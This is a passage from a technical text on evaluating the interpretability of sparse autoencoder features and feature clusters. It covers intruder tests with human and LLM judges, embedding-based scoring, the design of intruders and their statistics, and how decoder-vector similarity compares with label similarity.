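A name such as "restaurant meals" can fail because the cluster is incoherent or because the judge picked a bad name. An intruder test avoids this ambiguity by not asking for a description. The judge sees several items that supposedly belong together and one that doesn't, and tries to find the odd one out. This is easy if the other items share something recognisable, but otherwise the judge can only guess.

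### Word intrusion

The test comes from research on topic models, which identify themes in a document collection. A topic in such a model is a probability distribution over words, and researchers used to list its most probable words as evidence that it meant something. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested experimentally whether topics were meaningful to people. They took a topic's five most probable words, added an intruder, shuffled the six and asked online workers which word didn't belong. Most people pick "apple" from dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, but have no clear basis for choosing from car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire.

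The intruder had to meet two conditions. It had a low probability in the tested topic, so that it was unlikely to fit by accident. It also had a high probability in some other topic, because workers might otherwise have spotted it just for being a rare word. Eight workers answered each question, and the score, called model precision, is the share who found the intruder:

$$\mathrm{MP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbf{1}(i_s = \omega)$$

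Here $S$ is the number of workers, $i_s$ the word that worker $s$ picked and $\omega$ the intruder.

The wrong answers are worth keeping because they can show why a topic scored badly. One topic from *New York Times* articles had "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis" as its top words. Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, but it was a genuine member of the topic. The topic therefore scored almost nothing, although its other four words fit together well. In a topic with no theme, the wrong answers would have been scattered over all the words.

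Mayhew (2013), in lecture slides also titled *Reading Tea Leaves*, objected that the task measures homogeneity rather than coherence. His example is a possible topic for a document on curling: broom, ice, Canada, rock, sheet, stone. Anyone who knows the sport sees the connection, but a worker looking for the odd word out might well choose "Canada". The objection applies to features too. The cluster of Texan politics, sport and weather will probably score lower than a cluster of near-synonyms.

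### The test for a single feature

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the task to SAE features. Each question has five 32-token snippets. Four activate the feature, and the other, the intruder, activates a different feature but not this one. The four activating snippets come from the same randomly chosen tenth of the feature's activation range, so the test covers weak activations as well as strong ones.

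Markers surround the active tokens in the genuine snippets. An intruder without markers would be easy to spot, so it gets markers around randomly chosen tokens, matching the average number in the genuine snippets. The judge reads a few invented worked examples, then gives the number of the snippet it picks as the intruder. The feature's score is the judge's accuracy averaged over the ten activation levels. Random guessing would score 20%.

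An intruder test's result doesn't depend on how well an explainer labels the feature. In detection or fuzzing, a low score can mean that the feature is incoherent, that the explainer wrote a poor label, or that the judge misapplied a good one. The food feature failed detection because the explainer gave it a useless label about prepositions. An intruder test would show the judge the snippets about leftovers without a label. Paulo and Belrose count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell activating from non-activating examples, even if nobody can put the difference into words. The test's result still depends on the judge and on the choice of snippets.

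### Do models and people agree?

The first version of the study covered 56 features from SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. The two researchers did the human part themselves, answering 10 to 20 questions on a typical feature. They were right 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time on the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in the conference version, *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, extended this to 105 features, with an average human accuracy of 64%. The table gives the correlation between each model's scores and the human scores:

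| Judge | 56 features | 105 features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.52 |

The weakest judge found the intruder only 27% of the time, so its scores were mostly noise. The other judges rank features much as people do, but a correlation doesn't show whether their scores are higher or lower than people's. Claude mostly scored features lower than the human judges did, so its accuracy is a conservative estimate of theirs.

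The evidence for agreement between people is weaker. On 40 features, two human judges had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and Claude's correlations with them were 0.86 and 0.69. But each person answered only three to five questions per feature. If a judge's true accuracy on a feature is 65%, an estimate from four questions has a standard error of 24 percentage points. Two people answering different questions would be unlikely to agree so closely, so they presumably saw the same ones. Judges who hadn't designed the test would also provide better evidence.

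Removing the label didn't improve the ranking of features much. On the 105 features, fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the human intruder scores, compared with 0.75 for a model doing the intruder task and 0.48 for detection scores. The advantage of the intruder test is that a low score has fewer possible causes.

### Replacing the judge with an embedding model

Paulo and Belrose also propose a faster method, example embedding scoring. For each feature, it takes $n$ activating snippets with embeddings $e^+_i$ and $n$ non-activating ones with embeddings $e^-_i$. It then takes one more snippet of each kind as a query, $q^+$ and $q^-$, and computes how much closer each query is to its own kind:

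$$\Delta_+ = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\cos(q^+, e^+_i) - \cos(q^+, e^-_i)\right]$$

$$\Delta_- = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\cos(q^-, e^-_i) - \cos(q^-, e^+_i)\right]$$

Suppose a snippet about leftovers has a mean cosine of 0.6 to the feature's other snippets and 0.4 to the non-activating ones, so $\Delta_+$ is 0.2. A snippet about tax law has a mean cosine of 0.45 to the non-activating snippets and 0.40 to the activating ones, so $\Delta_-$ is 0.05. Each query is closer to its own group. The final score, computed over many queries, is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that mean similarity to the activating snippets minus mean similarity to the non-activating ones is higher for an activating query than for a non-activating query. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Because the method uses differences, a direction that all embeddings share does not affect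 the ranking.

The correlation with human intruder scores was only 0.48 for a small off-the-shelf embedding model. Such a model can't interpret the markers, and it compares whole snippets even though the feature may depend on a single token. For the conference version, Paulo and Belrose fine-tuned a larger embedding model on about 300 features from another network, which raised its correlation from 0.42 to 0.78.

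The fine-tuning still depends on labels indirectly. Paulo and Belrose trained only on features with good labels, those that scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. The resulting scores agree most closely with fuzzing, at 0.87. A label-free test should help most with coherent features that are hard to describe, and the training set probably contained few of them.

### From one feature to a cluster

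Four snippets from one member of a cluster test only that member. To test the cluster, the items have to come from different members, and there are several ways to do this:

| Genuine items | Intruder | High accuracy suggests that |
|---|---|---|
| One snippet from each of four members | A snippet from an outside feature | the members are active on related texts |
| Four members, each shown as a card of several snippets | An outside feature, shown the same way | the members are related as features |
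| Four members, each shown as the tokens it promotes | An outside feature, shown the same way | the members have related effects on the output |
| Four snippets from one member | A snippet from another member | the members are distinct from each other |

Single snippets are quick to read but noisy. If 90% of each member's snippets show the common theme, all four genuine snippets show it in only 66% of questions. In the rest, at least one genuine snippet looks odd too, even though the cluster is coherent. Cards with five or six snippets per member reduce this problem because one odd snippet has little effect. Testing each member separately first shows how much noise to expect.

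Lists of five tokens, like those Liu and Deng gave their judge, would suit the third version. The second and third versions can produce different results for the same cluster, for instance if its members are all active on text about Texas but promote unrelated words. Writing labels on the cards would make either version a label-based test again.

The fourth version detects near-duplicate features. A cluster of five near-identical features will score very well in the first version, but accuracy in the fourth will be close to 20% because nobody can tell their snippets apart. A useful cluster scores well in both. Paulo and Belrose ran a similar test within single features, taking all five snippets from one feature but the intruder from a different activation level. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak example among the strongest ones 51% of the time, but a strong example among weak ones only about 13%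 of the time, which is worse than guessing. One possible reason is that the strong example is the clearest of the five, so the judge picks one of the less clear ones as the intruder.

As with "taxis", the wrong answers help locate a problem. Suppose nine of a cluster's ten members are about food and one is about tax law. Each question uses four of the ten, so the tax feature appears in 40% of questions. In those questions, an ideal judge sees two odd items and picks the right one half the time, so its overall accuracy is 80%. Whenever it is wrong, it has picked the tax feature.

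A cluster that combines two themes is harder to catch. With five food features and five travel features, about 48% of questions contain two of each, and an ideal judge finds the intruder because it is the only item without a partner. Another 48% contain three of one kind and one of the other, so the judge has to guess between two odd items. The remaining 5% contain four features from one theme, and the judge again finds the intruder. Overall accuracy is 76%, almost as high as for the cluster with one misfit, even though no theme covers all ten features.

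Shorter questions better distinguish a cluster with one misfit from a cluster with two themes. With two members and one intruder, random guessing scores 33%. By the same reasoning, the cluster with one misfit scores 87% and the cluster with two themes scores 63%.

### Central and random examples

The score also depends heavily on which items represent the cluster. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, measured this for clusters of sentences from online book reviews. (These were not SAE features, but the test is the same.) They grouped the sentences by their embeddings and gave GPT-4.1 four sentences from one cluster and one from another. The four were either those closest to the centre of the cluster or a random selection, and the intruder came from either a random cluster or the nearest one:

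| Genuine sentences | Intruder from a random cluster | Intruder from the nearest cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the centre | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| Random | 77.4% | 72.4% |

Accuracy fell by 17 to 22 percentage points when random sentences replaced central ones, far more than when the intruder was made harder. The gap grows slightly after correcting for lucky guesses. If a judge can identify the intruder in a share $k$ of the questions and picks at random in the rest, its accuracy is $k + (1-k)/5$. By this formula, GPT-4.1 could identify the intruder in 93% of the questions with central sentences and random intruders, but only 72% with random sentences and random intruders, and 66% with random sentences and intruders from the nearest cluster.

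Sentences near the centre have similar embeddings, so they are often close to being paraphrases. An accuracy of 94% shows that most clusters have a recognisable core, but it is weak evidence about the sentences further out, which may make up most of the cluster. Even the figure for randomly chosen sentences excludes outliers, because the clustering algorithm assigns them to no cluster.

With features, the same choice arises twice, once for the members of the cluster and once for their snippets. Using the members nearest the centre and their strongest snippets gives the highest score. For a claim about the whole cluster, both members and snippets should be chosen at random. The central version is also worth running, since a large gap between the two scores suggests that the cluster has a good core with loosely related members around it.

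Majer and colleagues also read through the errors. In one question, three of the genuine sentences recommended a book or mentioned a must-read list, while the writer of the fourth noted that the book was on many such lists but didn't see why. GPT-4.1 picked the fourth as the intruder. Majer and colleagues blame the clustering, which had grouped opposite opinions together. In another question, GPT-4.1 missed an intruder that praised a book's opening among sentences that were mostly complaints. This mistake was GPT-4.1's own, but both errors lower the accuracy figure equally.

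### Choosing the intruder

Random intruders, like random negatives in detection, are often too easy to reject. An intruder from a neighbouring feature tests whether the cluster's boundary is in the right place. For example, an intruder from a recipe feature should be distinguishable from the members of a cluster labelled "restaurant meals".

Near intruders have the same drawback as the silhouette, because if an algorithm has split a good cluster in two, the nearest outside feature belongs with the members. Chang and colleagues suspected a similar problem when a topic model that allows correlated topics did worst in their study, since an intruder could come from a closely related topic. It makes sense to report accuracy on random and near intruders separately, because low accuracy on both suggests an incoherent cluster, while low accuracy on near intruders alone suggests a problem with the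 cluster's boundary.

Every feature in the cluster must also be inactive in the intruder snippet, which is easy to get wrong. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports that the tested feature was active somewhere in the intruder in 5.8% of questions. This barely affected the results, but a cluster of ten features has ten chances for such an overlap.

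The third option is to match the intruder to the genuine items in style, so that language, genre, length and layout don't reveal it. Jedryszek and Crook's study of Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure, shows why this matters. The items were stretches of 33 amino acids with the active ones marked. Over 5,640 questions on 141 features, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the intruder 34% of the time. A simple rule based only on which amino acids were marked found it 36% of the time. The rule also scored at least 50% on 16 of the 17 features where Claude did.

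In 150 questions, the intruder had the same most common marked amino acid as the genuine items. Claude answered 15% of these correctly, compared with 35% of the other questions about the same features. The test therefore measured whether a feature responds mainly to one amino acid, and gave no evidence that Claude noticed the biological context. The prompt probably contributed, because it told Claude to start with the identity of the amino acid.

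An equivalent in text is the feature that is active on "buffer", "buff" and "Buffy". It would probably pass an ordinary intruder test, because a snippet without "buff" between the markers would stand out from four that have it. The judge would correctly identify a pattern, but one of spelling rather than meaning. Chang and colleagues told their workers to go by meaning and ignore spelling and grammar. A stronger safeguard is to use intruders that share the surface pattern, such as a snippet about a buffet.

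### Cues in the format

A judge can sometimes pick out the intruder from the marks alone, without reading the items. Jedryszek and Crook centred each genuine stretch on the point of strongest activation, so its middle amino acid always had a mark. If they had placed the intruder's marks at random, a rule that picked the item with an unmarked centre would have been right 80% of the time. They avoided this by copying the pattern of marks from another genuine stretch of the same feature. A rule that used only the positions of the marks then scored 20.4%, practically chance. Paulo and Belrose place the intruder's marks at random, so anyone who uses their design with centred snippets should check for the same problem.

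A smaller cue remained, because the intruder sometimes had a different number of marks from the rest. Claude was right on 48% of the questions where the intruder had the most unusual number, compared with 32% elsewhere. Simple rules that guess the intruder from such cues take minutes to write, and a score clearly above 20% means that the cue helps give away the intruder. For text, the rules could pick the longest snippet, the one with the fewest marks or the only one with a line break.

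Claude was also more likely to find the intruder when it came last in the list (40%) than when it came first (28%). Shuffling the list prevents this bias from favouring particular features, and putting the intruder in each position equally often removes some of the noise. A more serious problem was that a short limit on answer length made clear features look incoherent. On 20 features that each respond to one amino acid, Claude scored 17% when it could write only 16 tokens and 97% when it could write 512.

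### How many questions to ask

If a judge answers $n$ independent questions and gets a share $p$ right, the standard error of the score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 77 correct answers out of 100, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.77 \times 0.23 / 100} = 0.042$, or about 4 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 69% to 85%. With 20 questions at the same accuracy, the standard error is more than 9 points.

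It takes very few questions to show that a cluster scores above chance, because a guessing judge gets five or more out of ten right only about 3% of the time. But this is a weak claim. In Jedryszek and Crook's study, 61 of the 141 features were significantly above chance, and only 17 reached 50% accuracy. It takes more questions to compare two scores, such as those of a real cluster and a null cluster. For a difference between 77% and 72% to be twice its standard error, each side needs about 600 questions. The questions are cheap, though, and Jedryszek and Crook paid $28.76 for all 5,640, or about half a cent each.

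The formula assumes that questions are independent, but questions about a small cluster are not. A cluster of five features has only five sets of four members. Once all five sets have been used, further questions add new snippets but no new combinations of features, so the score gets more precise for these snippets and members without covering a wider range of features.

The spread of questions over clusters also matters. An average of 77% can mean that every cluster scores 77%, or that the judge is right every time on 71% of the clusters and guessing on the other 29%. A hundred questions spread over 50 clusters give a fair estimate of the average, but two questions per cluster are too few to identify the bad clusters.

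## Where distance and label measures agree and disagree

A cluster's vectors can be close together while its labels differ in meaning, and the reverse also happens. Zhang and Wang compared the cosine similarity of decoder vectors with that of label embeddings for 95,206 pairs of features from 136 SAEs, about 700 pairs per SAE. The rank correlation over all pairs was moderate, at 0.42. Calculated separately for each SAE, it was positive in 130 of the 136, with a median of about 0.43. If both similarities followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.42 would mean that, of two randomly chosen pairs, the one with the closer vectors also has the more similar labels about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

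Noisy labels must account for some of the disagreement, but perfect labels wouldn't remove all of it. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare decoder similarity with a measure of joint activity that they call activation similarity:

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]}}$$

The activation similarity of two features is 0 if they are never active on the same token and 1 if their activations are always proportional. There is a proof that activation similarity and decoder vector similarity don't constrain each other, even in an SAE that reconstructs every activation perfectly. For example, an SAE could have one feature for Texas in political text and another for Texas in sports reports, with the same decoder vector but no token in common. It could also split one direction into two features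 that are always active together but have perpendicular decoder vectors. Explainers write labels from the texts that activate a feature, so the similarity between two features' labels can also differ from the similarity between their decoder vectors.

Two features can have close or distant vectors and similar or different labels, which gives four combinations. "Close" has to mean close relative to other pairs in the same sparse autoencoder (SAE), because typical cosine similarities vary so much between vector spaces.

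### Close vectors with similar labels

Some of the clearest examples come from HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for regions where points are denser than in their surroundings. It links neighbouring points, cuts the links from longest to shortest, keeps the groups that stay together over a wide range of cut-offs, and treats all other points as noise. In the informal 2024 post *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters*, a group signing as Team Steer applied HDBSCAN to the decoder vectors of SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B.

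The clustering classified most features as noise. In Gemma-2-2B the share was over 90% in every layer, and even in the best layer of GPT-2 Small only about 35% of features joined a cluster. Features classified as noise may still be meaningful or have related features, but they lie outside the crowded regions. Good results for the clusters therefore apply only to the most crowded part of the dictionary.

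One cluster from layer 0 of GPT-2 Small contains 17 features for compass directions. In Team Steer's table, five are for west, four each for north and south, three for east, and one for northeast. GPT-4o-mini's labels for the four north features are almost paraphrases of each other, all about a northern region, direction or place.

Distance and labels agree here because some features are near-copies that respond to variants of one word, such as "North" and "northern", while others respond to different words with related meanings. The SAE for layer 0 works on activations from before the model's first processing step, when a token's vector contains only the token's embedding and position. The cluster therefore mostly reflects how GPT-2 embeds single words. It is still coherent, though the near-copies add little evidence for that.

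Another cluster, from layer 5, has seven features for days of the week and one for "Yesterday". The day vectors can form a circle and still be close enough to cluster if they also share a direction for "day of the week". In the earlier calculation, seven vectors spaced evenly around a circle had a mean cosine of −1/6. If half of each vector's squared length lies along the shared direction, the mean cosine rises to 0.5 − 0.5/6, or about 0.42, which may be enough for HDBSCAN to group them.

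Team Steer discussed five clusters. The numbering suggests that layer 5 alone had over a thousand, so these examples show that good clusters exist but not how common they are.

### Close vectors with different labels

HDBSCAN also grouped five features in layer 5 that respond to different uses of the word "side". Three of the labels describe sides or aspects of a topic or argument, one describes dominance or control in a competition, and one describes attributes of an item. A similar cluster covers "points" in the sense of percentages, scores or directions. The post has no cosine figures for these clusters, but their members must be close enough for HDBSCAN to count the region as dense.

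This is probably because each decoder vector represents both the word and its sense. If the component for the word makes up 60% of each vector's squared length, any two of the features have a cosine of 0.6 even when their senses are unrelated. A distance-based measure will then rate the cluster as tight. The cluster is useful for studying how GPT-2 handles the word "side", but its members don't share a meaning. As with "buff", an ordinary intruder test could miss this problem unless the intruders also contain the word.

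Bad labels can have the same effect on the scores. A cluster from layer 8 has 11 features. Six have labels about food, including olive oil, baking times and a sesame seed pie. The other five mention punctuation (twice), numerical values, spatial relationships and adjustments to a space. The purity is therefore 6/11, or 0.55, if food counts as one category. GPT-4o-mini described the cluster as a whole in terms of cooking processes and ingredients.

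Team Steer concluded that the cluster's meaning becomes clear only when the features are read together. That may be right, because a feature for the commas in ingredient lists could easily get a label about punctuation. But six cooking features out of 11 would probably lead a model to write about cooking even if the other five had nothing to do with it. A better test would show a judge only the activating texts of those five. If most of the texts are recipes, the labels are at fault. If the features also activate on punctuation and numbers in legal or sports texts, the cluster is mixed.

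Feature splitting is a third cause of disagreement. In an idealised model by Suvorikova and colleagues, a parent feature in one SAE corresponds to several children in another. All have the same decoder vector, but each child is active on a different part of the parent's inputs. A child that accounts for a share $s$ of the parent's total squared activation has an activation similarity of $\sqrt{s}$ with the parent, which is 0.5 when the share is one quarter. Two children have an activation similarity of zero with each other. The children's labels will differ if the explainer names the contexts, such as Texan politics and Texan sport. But the children add the same direction to the activation, so distance is then a better guide than the labels to what they contribute.

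### Distant vectors with similar labels

Distance and label measures can disagree about spelling features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared features for words that begin with "a" or with "a" and a particular second letter. Accurate labels for two of these, such as "words beginning with ab" and "words beginning with ad", would be almost identical. But the median cosine over 231 pairs of decoder vectors was 0.14 in an SAE with 32,768 features and 0.008, almost a right angle, in one with 131,072. Some of the low cosines may come from poor matches, because the comparison used the best available feature for each prefix without requiring a minimum accuracy.

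Some features belong to one category but represent different values, like the days of the week. The distance between their vectors depends on how much of each vector represents the category and how much represents the particular value. Every label names the category, so label similarity identifies such a group more reliably than vector distance does.

Vague labels produce the same pattern without any real relation between the features. In an example from *SAEExplainer*, the public label of a feature in Gemma-2-9B was about coding syntax and web development. A text about HTML, written to fit that label, didn't activate the feature at all. A more specific label named the programming language Dart and one of its libraries, and a text written from it produced an activation of 135.5, well above the feature's recorded maximum of 80.6. With the public label, the feature would look similar to any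 feature for HTML, so the labels would overstate how closely the two are related. (Many features sharing one such label would be a descriptive collision.)

The decoder vectors can also mislead. Suvorikova and colleagues show that two decoder vectors at right angles can have exactly the same effect on the output, because later layers may turn both into the same change. If the labels describe effects, they will correctly match even though the cosine between the decoder vectors is zero.

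A detection test with the labels swapped can tell these causes apart. If the Dart feature's label works as well on the HTML feature's texts as on its own, the label is too vague. If the label "words beginning with ab" fails on texts for the "ad" feature, both labels are precise and the features are separate members of a category.

### Distant vectors with different labels

Most pairs of features in a large dictionary have both low decoder cosine and low label similarity, usually because the features are unrelated. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one label describes symbols in mathematical markup and the other describes the start of code blocks in Go and Rust. The decoder cosine was at most 0.11, and a language model rated the similarity of the labels 2 out of 10.

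*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) examines how features in one layer give rise to features in a later one. Two features that each have a low cosine similarity with a later feature can still activate it together. Suppose each has a cosine of 0.2 with the target direction, and the remaining parts of their vectors point in opposite directions. When the two features are equally active, these parts cancel and the sum points exactly in the target direction. The cosine between the two features is 0.04 − 0.96 = −0.92, close to the minimum of −1.

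A researcher might reasonably group such features into one supernode in a circuit diagram. Their labels may not show the connection, because one can describe a place and the other a grammatical context. Only testing whether the features activate together, or measuring their combined effect, would find it.

### A purity score at its lowest possible value

Category counts can make distance and labels seem to agree when they don't. In the comparison by Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, overall purity was 0.854 for token histograms, 0.760 for the graph kernel and 0.754 for decoder cosine. The decoder cosine figure appears to be just the share of features in the most common category, symbolic features.

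Overall purity can never be lower than the share of features that are symbolic. In each cluster, the largest category has at least as many members as the symbolic category, so the largest categories together contain at least as many features as there are symbolic features. Purity equals the symbolic share when symbolic features are the largest category in every cluster. This happened in a variant of the graph method with directed edges, where all clusters were mainly symbolic in ten runs with different random seeds and purity was 0.754 every time.

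Based on their sizes and purities, nine of the graph method's ten clusters are mainly symbolic and together contain about 1,473 symbolic features. The overall symbolic share of 0.754 is 1,544 of the 2,048 features, so the other 71 symbolic features must be in the tenth cluster. That cluster has 161 features, 83 of them alphabetic, which leaves room for the 71. The graph method's entire lead over decoder cosine comes from this cluster, where alphabetic features outnumber symbolic ones by 12.

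Decoder vectors may still be related to character type despite the minimum score for decoder cosine, because purity depends only on the largest category in each cluster. A decoder cluster could be 45% alphabetic, compared with at most 25% of all features, and still count as symbolic. Adjusted mutual information would have detected that difference. The decoder clusters had almost nothing in common with the graph clusters. Their adjusted Rand index was 0.002, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical groupings.

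The histograms scored highest because they count the same tokens that determine a feature's category. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues took the 30 tokens that occur most often near a feature's strong activations, classified each by its characters, and gave the feature the most common type as its category. Two features with the same histogram must therefore have the same category, whatever their meaning. A comparison based only on which top tokens two features share has the same advantage and scored 0.839. The graphs also start from these tokens but replace their identities with frequencies, which removes much of the advantage.

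The shared input also affects the study's robustness test, in which the graph method's purity ranged from 0.655 to 0.812 under different settings. A purity of 0.655 is possible only if the most common category covers at most 65.5% of the features, so the settings must have changed the categories as well as the clusters. A fair comparison would keep the categories fixed and take them from another source, such as people who sort the features by their activating texts.

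### Matching features across training runs

A stronger link between distance and labels appears when researchers compare two SAEs. Song and colleagues trained SAEs several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and measured how far the dictionaries agreed. Their score is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries of $F$ features with decoder vectors $w_i$ and $w'_j$, it is

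$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{F}\,\max_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\left|\cos\left(w_i, w'_{\sigma(i)}\right)\right|$$

Here $\sigma$ assigns every feature in one dictionary a different partner in the other. The best assignment doesn't always pair nearest neighbours. Suppose one feature has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with the two possible partners, and another has 0.85 and 0.1. Pairing the first feature with its nearest neighbour leaves the second with 0.1, for an average of 0.5. Swapping the partners gives 0.8 and 0.85, for an average of about 0.83. A score of 1 means the dictionaries are identical except for the order, length and sign of their vectors.

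On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the score was 0.82 for TopK SAEs and 0.47 for SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty. Song and colleagues then tested whether matched features of the TopK SAEs had similar labels. GPT-4.1 wrote a label for each feature from its ten strongest examples and rated how similar the two labels in a pair were, from 1 to 10. The averages come from 20 pairs in each range:

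| Decoder cosine | Matched pairs | Mean label similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.71 |
| 0.11–0.20 | 311 | 2.19 |
| 0.20–0.34 | 975 | 3.27 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.12 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.28 |

The clear trend is good evidence that labels are fairly stable when two SAEs learn nearly the same vector. But 83% of the pairs fall in the top range, which is so wide that the table can't show how similar labels are at a cosine of, say, 0.65. The matching must also give every feature a partner, even when the feature has no real counterpart. Of 16,384 random directions in Pythia-160M's 768-dimensional activation space, the closest to a given feature would typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.15 with it. Chance alone could therefore produce pairs as close as those in the lowest range.

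Individual pairs can also depart from the trend. Two features with labels about the colour yellow scored 9 out of 10, although their cosine was between 0.34 and 0.58. Another pair in the same range, with one label about diseases and one about important scientific terms, scored only 5.

Some labels may describe the prompt rather than the feature. The pipeline marked active tokens with double angle marks, and 5 of the 50 example labels that Song and colleagues print mention angle brackets, though none of the five is in the top cosine range. In one pair with a cosine between 0.11 and 0.20, one label is about paired symbols in markup and the other is about closing angle brackets. GPT-4.1 rated the similarity of these two labels 6 out of 10. If the explainer mistook the marks for part of the text, that similarity is an artefact of the marking.

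None of this tests a cluster directly. Matched features are supposed to be copies of one feature, whereas a useful cluster contains different features from the same dictionary. The cosines between those features will often be in the middle ranges, where matched pairs had quite different labels. A high PW-MCC can't rule out bad clusters either. If two runs produced identical dictionaries, a clustering algorithm with fixed settings would find the same clusters in both, including any spurious ones.

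A low score is still a useful warning that a cluster found in one run may not exist in the next. Clusters of rare features are most at risk. In the TopK SAEs, matched features that were active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had a mean cosine of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent ones. One could check a cluster directly by testing whether its members' counterparts in the second SAE also form a cluster.

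### What happened in topic modelling

Researchers on topic models have more experience with automatic coherence scores, and it isn't entirely encouraging. They first judged models by how well they predicted unseen text. According to *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* (2022), Chang and colleagues found that this measure was negatively correlated with human judgments of coherence, and in 2014 Lau and colleagues introduced a replacement that was positively correlated with human preferences. The replacement, normalised pointwise mutual information or NPMI, measures how much more often two words occur together than chance predicts:

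$$\mathrm{NPMI}(u,v) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}}{-\log P(u,v)}$$

Here $P(u)$ is the share of text windows that contain word $u$, and $P(u,v)$ is the share that contain both words. NPMI is 1 if the words only occur together, is 0 if they are independent, and approaches −1 if they never occur together. If "dog" and "cat" each occur in 1% of windows and together in 0.2%, NPMI is 0.48. A topic's score is the average NPMI over pairs of its top words. The same formula measures joint activity when features replace words.

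NPMI became the standard evidence that new topic models, including neural ones, were better than older ones. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle et al., 2021) pointed out that nobody had checked NPMI against human judgment for neural models, and that no recent paper on those models had used human evaluations of coherence. In its comparison, the neural models could reach relatively high NPMI, but people couldn't meaningfully distinguish them from a classical baseline. *A Topical Approach to Capturing Customer Insight In Social Media* (2023) summarises the result by saying that automatic scores exaggerate the differences between models.

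The two findings are compatible because a score can correlate with human ratings by separating nonsense from good topics, yet fail to rank two good models. The monosemanticity score for image features had the same weakness. Developers also tend to keep the models that score well, which favours models that raise the score without improving the topics.

One successful comparison with human judgment isn't enough to validate a measure of feature clusters. A cosine threshold that works for a TopK SAE may fail for a Matryoshka SAE, and the same label score may mean something different with a new explainer. People should therefore rate a fresh sample of clusters whenever the SAE design, the explainer or the clustering method changes. The sample should include clusters with similar scores, because the score is most likely to fail on those.

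### Which measure answers which question

The right measure depends on what the cluster is for:

| Question | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Do the features add similar directions to the activation? | Decoder cosine | Doesn't show whether they are active on related text |
| Are they active at the same time? | Activation similarity or another measure of joint activity | Separates alternatives such as Monday and Tuesday |
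| Do their activating texts share a theme? | Intruder test on texts from different members | Can reward a shared word or spelling |
| Will someone searching by topic find them together? | Label similarity or a judge's rating of the labels | Carries over every fault in the labels |
| Do they have the same effect on the output? | Switching features off and comparing the changes | Applies only to the prompts tested |

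Decoder cosine and joint activity each give part of the answer to the last question. Suvorikova and colleagues define the causal similarity of two features by removing each one's contribution and comparing the resulting changes in the output over many inputs. If the later layers respond to small changes in a fixed, linear way, it is a product:

$$s^{causal}_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\cdot\cos(Jw_i, Jw_j)$$

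The matrix $J$ converts a small change in the activation into a change in the output. The second factor is therefore the cosine of the two decoder vectors after the later layers have transformed them. Language models aren't linear, so the formula is an approximation, but it shows why neither measure is enough alone. Features for Monday and Tuesday that are never active on the same token have a causal similarity of zero, however close their vectors are. They belong together in a map of the dictionary, but they should share a supernode for a single prompt only if both are active on that prompt and switching off either one changes the answer in a similar way.

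## Why agreement among model-written labels can be empty

The labels in a cluster can agree because the features are alike or because the same process wrote all the labels, and a label-based measure gives a high score in both cases. Suppose each of six labels has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, four or more labels will be wrong in only about one cluster in 800, and the wrong labels will usually differ from each other, which lowers the score. If a single shared cause produces every error, all six labels will be wrong in one cluster in ten, and the score will rise because they will tend to be wrong in the same way.

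### Where one error can reach many labels

To produce a label-based score, an explainer model writes a label from each feature's activating examples, and a judge or an embedding model then evaluates the labels. Features in the same dictionary normally go through the same steps, so a fault in one step can affect many labels.

The examples usually come from one collection of text. If it consists mostly of court records, features for dates, names and sums of money may all get labels about law. The pipeline also marks every example the same way, and an explainer can mistake the marks for part of the text, as may have happened with the labels about angle brackets. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such choices by varying the text collection, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the labels. For simulation scores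 on Pythia-160M, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE's design for less than 7%. Yet the labels for a given feature stayed similar across conditions, even when their scores differed substantially. Getting nearly the same label twice is therefore weak evidence that the label is good.

The explainer has the same tendencies and instructions for every feature. Patel and colleagues also include the prompt under study in its input, so it labels each feature in the Dallas question's attribution graph with that question in its context. It is allowed to use the question only to resolve ambiguities, but this still pushes the label of every ambiguous feature in the graph towards Texas.

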